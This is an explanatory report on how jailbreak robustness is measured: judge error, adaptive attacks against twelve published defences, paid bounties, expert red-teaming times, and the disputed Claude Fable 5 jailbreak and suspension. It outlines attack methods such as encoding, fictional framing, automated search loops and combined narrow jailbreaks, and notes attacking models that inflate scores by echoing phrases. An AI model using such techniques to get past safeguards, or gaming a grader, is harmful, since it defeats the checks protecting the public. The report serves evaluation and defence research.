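Attempts are also not independent when they repeat one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the number of attempts is informative only if the prompt varies or if the target or its defence behaves randomly. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block the thousandth copy of a prompt if it blocked the first. The paper recommends reporting how many different replies the attempts produced, though a low count may only mean that a filter sent the same refusal each time.

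Success rates grow at different speeds as attempts increase, so which attack looks strongest can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one behind after a single attempt was ahead after fifteen. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna. A program that rewrote requests succeeded on 64% of them when it could use up to 25 replies, while a fictional framing succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both were limited to five replies, the rewriting program's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional framing's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting program from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole difference.

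### How judges err

People can't read every reply in a large test, so researchers automate the judging. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual yes-or-no methods into searches for listed words, classifiers trained on labelled text, and general language models that follow written instructions.

The crudest method is to search for words, and a common version counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the word search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to the judging model. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they inspected, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor an answer.

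The trained classifier wasn't uniformly more lenient than the judging model. For the fictional framing, it counted no successes, while the judging model counted 37.3%, so a reader can't correct for the choice of judge by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Studies disagree about how good judging models are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. A classifier from the HarmBench project agreed on 88.3% of the first set. Timm and colleagues report that their leaderboard's panel of three automated judges matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples.

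*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,642 human labels, found judges to be much less reliable. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges were right little more than half of the time. One of them was the HarmBench classifier that did well in Mu's study.

The choice of replies probably explains much of the gap. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This leaves out plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, and keeps the replies most likely to confuse a judge. Mu's first set included refusals and the second did not, but only 73 of the second set's 330 replies were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. Judges seem fairly reliable on a typical mixture of replies but unreliable on those a determined attack produces.

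Even a good judge can produce a misleading success rate when few attacks succeed. In Mu's first set, JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes. At that error rate, a defence that stopped every attack would still appear to let about 6% of them through.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because one mistake by the judge is enough to count a request as broken. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, independently each time, a hundred harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on very many attempts had the highest success rate of several attacks. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed. The paper recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request instead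 of stopping at the first.

The judge's errors can also favour the defender. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that a strong attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that the judge counts a successful attack as a failure. They add that a defence could use the judge as its output filter. The filter would block every reply that the judge would count as harmful, so the defence would score perfectly however many harmful replies the judge missed.

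### When a forbidden answer is useless

A reply can comply with a harmful request and still be of no use to the attacker. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, tries to allow for this. A model rates how specific the reply is (s) and how convincing (c), each from 1 to 5, and the score is

z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625, and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. A vague reply fails even if it contains no refusal.

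A convincing reply may still be wrong. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately ignored accuracy, so malicious code that wouldn't run could count as harmful if the model had tried to comply. This is reasonable for measuring whether refusal training held, but it reveals little about how dangerous the replies are. Rando and colleagues also point out that people without expertise struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

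Researchers can avoid the problem by asking harmless questions with known answers in the same disguise that the jailbreak uses. Anthropic did this in the *Constitutional Classifiers++* experiment described earlier, where disguising science questions cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and 32.3% with another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first technique and about 15% under the second.

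These two techniques could have the same attack success rate if both got past the filters every time, even though an attacker would much prefer the first. However, the questions tested general scientific reasoning, not the ability to produce the long instructions that someone building a weapon would need.

### A fixed test of seven models

In a fixed test, every system receives the same prepared prompts. Niloy and Rahaman ran one in November 2026 on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 50 prompts for each of five kinds of attack and sent every prompt to every model once, which gave 1,750 replies.

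Microsoft's Phi-4 judged the replies, although it was also one of the seven models tested. It labelled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The main measure counts the harmful and partly harmful replies. Niloy and Rahaman also applied a rule that counted any reply of at least 50 characters as a success unless it contained a listed refusal phrase. All figures are percentages of 250 prompts.

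| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

Disguised spelling and encoding worked best, with 62.3% of replies at least partly harmful across the seven models. Hypothetical or fictional framing was next at 53.4%, followed by role play at 14.0%, commands to override the safety rules at 8.0% and plain harmful requests at 7.7%. Larger models did somewhat better on average, but with only seven models tested, the trend could easily be chance.

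The two judges rank different models as weakest. The simple rule ranks Llama-3.1-8B last and makes it appear far worse than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, although the two are almost equal under the main measure. Much of the difference arose because the rule recognised refusals only if they used straight apostrophes. It therefore counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B.

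The main measure relies on verdicts from Phi-4, which saw only the first 500 characters of each reply. Nobody has yet validated those verdicts properly, and a first check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Niloy and Rahaman also saw the results before deciding to count partly harmful replies. Excluding those replies lowers the overall rate from 29.1% to 2.6%. The study is therefore better evidence that these models respond differently to different kinds of attack than of how often any of them gives dangerous help.

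A model's score depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the judge. Phi-4 gave harmful or partly harmful replies to 62% of the disguised prompts but to none of the plain requests or override commands. If Niloy and Rahaman had left out the disguised prompts, Phi-4's overall rate would have been 9.5% instead of 20%. A fixed test is cheap to run, repeatable and compares models fairly, but a low score is evidence only about the prompts in the test.

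### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how reliable such scores are. They designed attacks against each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

The study's attacks are four versions of the same loop. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, and uses the most promising prompts to propose better ones.

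Gradient-based attacks calculate which tokens to change. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training proposes a prompt, receives the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions per request, and the researchers update its weights to make it better at attacking the particular defence. The model also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the best earlier prompts, with a limit of 800 queries. Finally, more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

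The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | Kind | Meant to stop | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Added prompt text | Jailbreaks | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Added prompt text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
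| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Prompt injection | Above 80% |
| MELON | Hidden test | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Only two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks: RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, and circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's computation when it starts a harmful answer. The other ten try to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other data. The techniques overlap, but a prompt injection has to make an assistant take one particular action, such as sending an email, which may not look harmful to the model. The high success rates against the four filters therefore don't show that an attacker could get instructions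 for a weapon past a filter designed to detect them.

Nasr and colleagues measured both jailbreak defences on HarmBench and checked the successful attacks by hand. The check was necessary because a program optimised for a score may raise it without carrying out a real attack. Against StruQ, for example, their attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times so that the target would echo it.

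The figures above 90% also depend on the model behind the defence. In the search tests, GPT-5 Mini resisted better than the other models. The attack succeeded in 75% of cases when GPT-5 Mini had no extra defence and in 47% to 81% with one added, depending on the defence. The benchmark's own fixed attack had succeeded in no cases. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the lower figures, but they didn't test this.

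The contest covered only prompt injection. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. Hundreds of people had more chances to succeed than a single run of the program, so the comparison favours them. Still, the best individual who attempted all 29 beat the program, succeeding in 75%. Most individual submissions failed, and in many of the contest's challenges people succeeded more often against the defended model than the undefended one. Participants' skill and effort varied too much for these success rates to measure how well a defence works.

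### What the attackers could see

Some of these attacks used information that a chat window doesn't provide. The gradient attack on RPO required the model's weights. The reinforcement learning attack on RPO and circuit breakers scored each prompt partly by the probability of the model producing a chosen harmful text, which requires access to token probabilities. The search attack on the filters used their confidence scores. None of the results for the two jailbreak defences, RPO and circuit breakers, comes from an attacker who saw only the model's replies.

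The results show that successful prompts exist, but not how long a chat user would need to find one. There is some reason to expect that a chat user could. The successful prompt that Nasr and colleagues print for RPO is a readable fictional framing of the kind people have written by hand for years. They also saw no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without the added prompt text. UK AISI's boundary attack worked without such information, although it took hundreds of thousands of queries.

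### Newer models over fifteen rounds

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts against newer models. They ran 945 contests across 21 scenarios, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read all earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round, as a chatbot does when a user opens a new conversation. A program checked the output for a specific violation, such as a leaked code, so the result rarely depended on a judge's opinion.

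| Defender | Success in round 1 (%) | Success by round 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 16.8 |

A test that stopped after one message would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

Learning from earlier attempts accounted for much of the increase, at least in the three scenarios where Jain and colleagues tested it separately. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and in none when it could not. On a different selection of contests, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A chat user can avoid this defense by opening a new conversation, unless the provider monitors requests across conversations.

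Opus and GPT-5.4 look about equally secure in the table, but they had quite different weaknesses. In follow-up contests over a password the defender had to keep secret, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts against Opus and 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4. In a scenario with forged reviewer scores, Gemini failed 26 of 60 times, and the other two models failed once between them. Different scenarios could have changed the ranking.

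Most of the 21 scenarios involve prompt injection or leaked data, and none involves a request for dangerous knowledge, so the percentages aren't jailbreak rates. The attacking models may also have refused to try some methods that a person would use.

### Does a defence have to survive an attacker who moves second?

A researcher who publishes a defence has made a move that everyone can study. The attacker then chooses a method that suits it. Let s(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D. A fixed test measures this for some known attack a₀, while an attacker who moves second looks for the best one:

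max_a s(a, D) ≥ s(a₀, D).

A fixed test can therefore show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. They accept that their own tests have the same limit. An adaptive test that fails to break a defence doesn't prove that nobody can, though it is better evidence of strength than a test using a list of old prompts.

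They also point out that for a decade, researchers published defences for image classifiers that did well in their own tests, and others broke them with variants of known attacks. Language models are harder to test in this way. Rando and colleagues explain that gradient-based attacks reliably found the worst case for images, whereas the best attacks on language models often come from people, who use persuasion or long conversations that are difficult to automate. A weak automated attack may therefore make a defence look better than it is.

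Skilled attacks matter even if most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot have little skill, because unskilled attackers can copy them. Jain and colleagues replayed recorded sequences of successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against a different one. People who could never have found a working attack can therefore use it, at least until the provider blocks it. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. That protection is worth having, and a fixed test measures it fairly well, but a provider that fears even one successful attack in biology can't plan only for the average attacker.

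Another objection is that the study assumes almost unlimited computing power, which nobody attacking a commercial chatbot has, and that the provider can limit queries. But the search attacks gained little from a large budget. Where an attack succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. These attacks were prompt injections, though, and used feedback that a chat user might lack. The reinforcement learning attacks on RPO and circuit breakers needed far more work, and Nasr and colleagues don't report how well an attack with less computing power would have done. The objection therefore still limits what the study shows about ordinary attackers against those two defences.

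The strongest objection is that a jailbreak may take too many resources to matter. Locks and safes are useful even though they can be broken, and no provider promises that its model is impossible to jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as strong if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is right for general claims of robustness but too strict for a provider that can also suspend accounts and retrain its filters. A published defence stays fixed while attackers work on it, but a provider can respond to each new attack. Rando and colleagues reply that complicated, secret and constantly changing systems are hard for outsiders to test, so an apparent gain may hide a weakness. They also warn that progress against typical attacks may not carry over to the worst case.

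The argument about attacker effort changes the standard a defense must meet, but testers still need adaptive attackers. A provider that claims a break would take 100,000 queries, or many hours of expert work, can know this only if capable people have tried to do it with fewer queries or in less time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting attack success at several budgets, along with what the attacker could see and how the testers judged the replies. A provider could then compare the number of queries a break takes with the number it would allow before suspending an account.

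## Universal jailbreaks and human red teaming

To learn how much work a jailbreak takes, a provider has to let capable people attempt one. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its filters in several rounds, and experts at UK AISI have timed their own attacks on systems from several companies. Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, and the results depend a good deal on where the testers set the threshold for success.

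### Most questions, all questions, or half the detail

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in one domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. Someone who has one is effectively using a model without safeguards.

To test for this, researchers have to put numbers in place of "vast majority" and "highly detailed". Say they choose n target questions. The reply to question i gets a score sᵢ for the harmful detail it contains, and uᵢ is the average score of replies from a model without safeguards. The technique passes if

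(number of questions with sᵢ ≥ d · uᵢ) ≥ k.

Here d is the share of the unguarded model's detail that a reply must contain, and k is the number of questions the technique must get the model to answer at that level of detail. Anthropic has used several settings of d and k.

| What Anthropic counted | Questions (n) | Answers needed (k) | Detail needed (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak, 2025 bounty | 10 | 10 | Half |
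| Universal jailbreak, 2026 study | 8 | 8 | Half |
| "High-risk vulnerability", 2026 study | 8 | 6 | Half |

The definition in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is looser than any of these. It requires only that the technique work on a majority of the target queries, so five answers out of eight would be enough. UK AISI sets no fixed number of questions but expects a universal jailbreak to extract answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

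Moving the threshold can change the result a lot. In the 2025 bounty, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

### Why defenders worry most about universal jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned with a novice with no scientific training who wants to carry out a long, technical process. The novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so the jailbreak has to be reliable. It also has to work at nearly every step, because a jailbreak that gets only one question answered leaves the novice stuck at the next.

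They illustrate this with a simple model of a process with N steps. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed help with all of them is

0.6^N,

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is only an illustration. It also depends on the attacker needing help with everything. Someone who already knew eight of the ten steps would have a 36% chance of getting the other two.

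Treating every jailbreak as an emergency would also leave a provider less time for the dangerous ones. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks for its models, most of which unlock requests that the filters block only as a safety margin.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the 2025 bounty aimed only at a universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in a 2026 post on grading jailbreaks. The company wrote that a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, can be serious enough to require a response even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

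Attackers can also combine narrow techniques. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of the four winning teams in a 2025 contest answered all eight questions with several separate jailbreaks. Universality is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a jailbreak would help a novice through a long process, but a poor measure of the danger from a cyberattacker who needs one good exploit or a chemist who is missing one step.

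### How a bounty works

Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers. Participants get access to the defended model and a list of questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must develop a technique that gets detailed answers to every question, then submit the model's replies.

For grading, a model without safeguards first answers the same questions. A language model turns those answers into a *rubric*, a list of the key points that a useful reply would contain. Another model then scores each submitted reply against the rubric. A reply passes if it earns at least half the average score of the model without safeguards.

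Participants can raise their scores without really getting past the defence. The best reports in the 2025 bounty mostly relied on rewording the question until it was nearly harmless or on drawing out very long replies, which earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these testers had exploited the grading more than the filters. They also acknowledge that the rubric did not reliably separate ordinary knowledge from information that would help an attacker, which can make scores too high or too low.

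Payment rises with the number of questions answered. The maximum was $15,000 in the 2025 bounty and between $25,000 and $35,000 in later rounds. For most of the 2025 bounty, participants could revise a report once after learning which of their replies had passed, which a real attacker without expertise could not do.

Nobody watches the participants work, so Anthropic estimates their hours from usage logs. It divides time into short slots, counts those in which a person sent at least one query, and multiplies the count by the slot length. In the 2025 bounty, Anthropic also paid participants $50 per survey to report their own hours and used the answers to calibrate the estimate. The calibrated estimate had a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" is close to the low end of that interval. Sharma and colleagues warn that people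 may overstate their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

### The 2025 bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the 2025 bounty. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Over two months they submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions at half the detail.

More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, while only four answered the hardest. With ten questions as easy as the easiest one, the bounty might well have produced a universal jailbreak.

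The filters in this test were the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. So the result is evidence that filters can make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, but not that filters with a refusal rate users would accept can do the same.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did on the sixth and seventh.

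Anthropic judged that one of the four teams had a universal jailbreak. Another team's was borderline because the team had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question and rework its prompts for some of the others. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether a reply was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and didn't ban people who kept triggering them. However, a real attacker isn't limited to a week.

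### Four systems and 21 serious weaknesses

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) compares how often paid testers found a high-risk vulnerability in each of the four filter systems described earlier. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight questions at half the detail. The last two columns give rates per million queries. The intervals are calculated here from the published counts.

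| System | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals are wide because the counts are small. They treat each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare, independent events. If the expected number of weaknesses is λ, the chance of finding at most one is

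e^(−λ) · (1 + λ).

The upper limit for the probe system is the λ at which the chance of finding at most one, e^(−λ)(1 + λ), is 2.5%. This λ is 5.57, which gives 5.57 per 198,000 queries, or 28 per million. The lower limit is the λ at which the chance of finding at least one, 1 − e^(−λ), is 2.5%, which gives about 0.1 per million.

The interval for the probe system overlaps most of the interval for the separate classifiers, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. Testers found 14 weaknesses in the two systems, only one of them in the probe system, which received 22% of the queries. If both systems were equally secure, the probe system should have had about three of the 14, and it would have had one or none about 15% of the time. Chance could therefore easily explain why its published rate was nearly three quarters lower.

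The evidence for checking prompts and replies together is somewhat better. The three newer systems do this, and they had eight weaknesses in a total of 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, they would have eight or fewer of the 21 weaknesses about 4.5% of the time. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence because it groups the systems after the results are known. One skilled person may also find several related weaknesses, which would mean the weaknesses aren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

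The rounds differed in other ways. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It increased the pay for universal jailbreaks and reduced it for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also added a 5% bonus for each reply with at least three quarters of the unguarded model's detail. The net effect of these changes is hard to guess. Practice rubrics should make attacks easier to develop, but lower pay for partial success gives people less reason to submit an attack that answers only six questions, which would have counted as a serious weakness.

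The discovery rate per query also depends on how testers work. The probe system received about 114 queries for each estimated hour of testing, which suggests that participants sent many of them quickly or with a script. A script that sends thousands of weak prompts lowers the discovery rate even if the filter hasn't improved.

Discovery times are even harder to compare. Testers found four jailbreaks for the separate classifiers that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Serious weaknesses in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one found in the probe system took 30 hours.

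Anthropic points out that 30 hours is the longest minimum time among the four systems. But that figure comes from a single result, and the fastest of 13 results will usually be quicker than a single one. Anthropic itself prefers the rate per query, partly because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the cascade to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions this only in a footnote, but it is probably the most important result for interpreting the bounties, because it shows that paid testers sent 569,000 queries without finding jailbreaks that other people could find.

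### What hours without a break can show

For the probe system, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. If people found such jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in H hours would be

e^(−rH).

If red teamers find universal jailbreaks at a rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in H hours drops to 5% when rH is about 3. Finding none in 1,736 hours therefore makes a rate above 3/1,736 per hour unlikely, but is compatible with one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that would cost an attacker $58,000, which a criminal group or government could afford.

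The rate isn't really constant, though. In the public challenge, nobody passed all the levels in the first five days, but four teams did in the next two. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it could have reported thousands of hours without a success.

Hours from different people aren't interchangeable either. The 183 active participants in the 2025 bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each. If a break takes one skilled person 100 hours, as it did for the exchange classifier, adding people who give up after 26 hours won't produce it. Someone with better tools or more experience might need far less time. Participants may also withhold their best technique if it is worth more to them than the prize.

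If hundreds of motivated people fail to jailbreak a system over several weeks, then copying a known jailbreak from a forum probably won't work, and most casual attackers will fail too. Long testing can also support a comparison between two systems if similar people attack both under the same rules. For claims about the most capable attackers, the testers' skill matters more than the number of hours they spent.

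### Expert time at UK AISI

UK AISI employs some of the most experienced jailbreakers, and by December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. In its work on biology with OpenAI and Anthropic that year, the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

The time they needed varied widely. The institute compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the older system took ten minutes of expert time, while jailbreaking the newer one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

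Part of that gap exists because a published attack already worked on the older system. The experts only had to find and apply it, while for the newer system they had to invent a technique. The comparison also covers only two systems, and the institute chose it to illustrate progress in one of the best-defended domains.

Progress was also uneven across types of harm and providers. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company can therefore truthfully say that its model is very hard to jailbreak for biological misuse, even if easy jailbreaks for other harms are public.

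Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The time depends on the experts' skill and on what they learned from earlier systems, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. It also measures only how long it takes to make the model comply, not whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

The institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no comparison of expert hours newer than these figures. Hours may also become less informative as attackers automate the search, as the institute did in February 2026, because an automated search mainly uses up queries and accounts that get flagged.

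### Claims about Fable 5 and its successor

Anthropic had more reason to be confident in its safeguards before and during the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 than with any earlier system. SecurityWeek reports that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's statement of 12 June, the US government, UK AISI, private companies and its own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, also without finding one. UK AISI's testing matters most, given its record. Anthropic still expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

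Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator posted what he presented as harmful cybersecurity and chemistry output from Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that he said he had used several AI agents together, and that he published what he described as the system prompt. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken.

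Anthropic disagreed. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the posted outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Anthropic's filters also keep running when a user gets the model to stop refusing.

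This answer is plausible, and a screenshot is weak evidence because the reply may have come from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. But Anthropic itself judged the outputs harmless, and outsiders can't check its logs.

The Amazon researchers' bypass, which led to the government order of 12 June, is better documented. Anthropic confirmed that it worked and said it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. The filter did fail, but the failure was narrow and gave an attacker almost nothing new.

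A third claim comes from *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), which reports tests by 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI. Eleven previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The government order cut the testing short, so the true figure for Fable 5 could be higher and the improvement smaller. The count also gives equal weight to jailbreaks that unlock rude text and those that unlock help with a weapon.

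On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's July tests, described earlier, also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but did find one for Grok 4.5. Together, the June and July claims establish at least one narrow bypass for Fable 5.

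Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This claim is weaker than the one about Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak could get a lower rating if it were very hard to find or use. There was also less outside testing before release. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, although it had tested Mythos 5.

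## How serious a jailbreak is

Some jailbreaks make a chatbot swear and others unlock help with a cyberattack, so knowing only that someone has jailbroken a model does little to help a company or government decide how to respond. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over one jailbreak finding, and Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

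Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. The government then learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass, which had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Friday, June 12, the government issued an export-control order, which restricts who may receive or use a technology. The order required Anthropic to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationalities immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,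 Claude Mythos 5* described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

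### Whether the finding justified the order

Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day. The company called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and denied that it justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

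Anthropic's main evidence is that weaker models could do the same. It says Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could produce the exploit. If that is right, any capability the order took away was still available to attackers from a model that remained online.

The government has said much less in public. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the concern as straightforward: if people can jailbreak a leading model into producing tools for cyberattacks, those tools may reach people who would misuse them.

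There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on this concern. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the public, and a fairly ordinary request had got past them within three days. The comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't by itself rule out that the same technique, used on harder code, would find flaws that only Fable 5 can find. An official who was still unsure about this might prefer to suspend the model first and restore it later.

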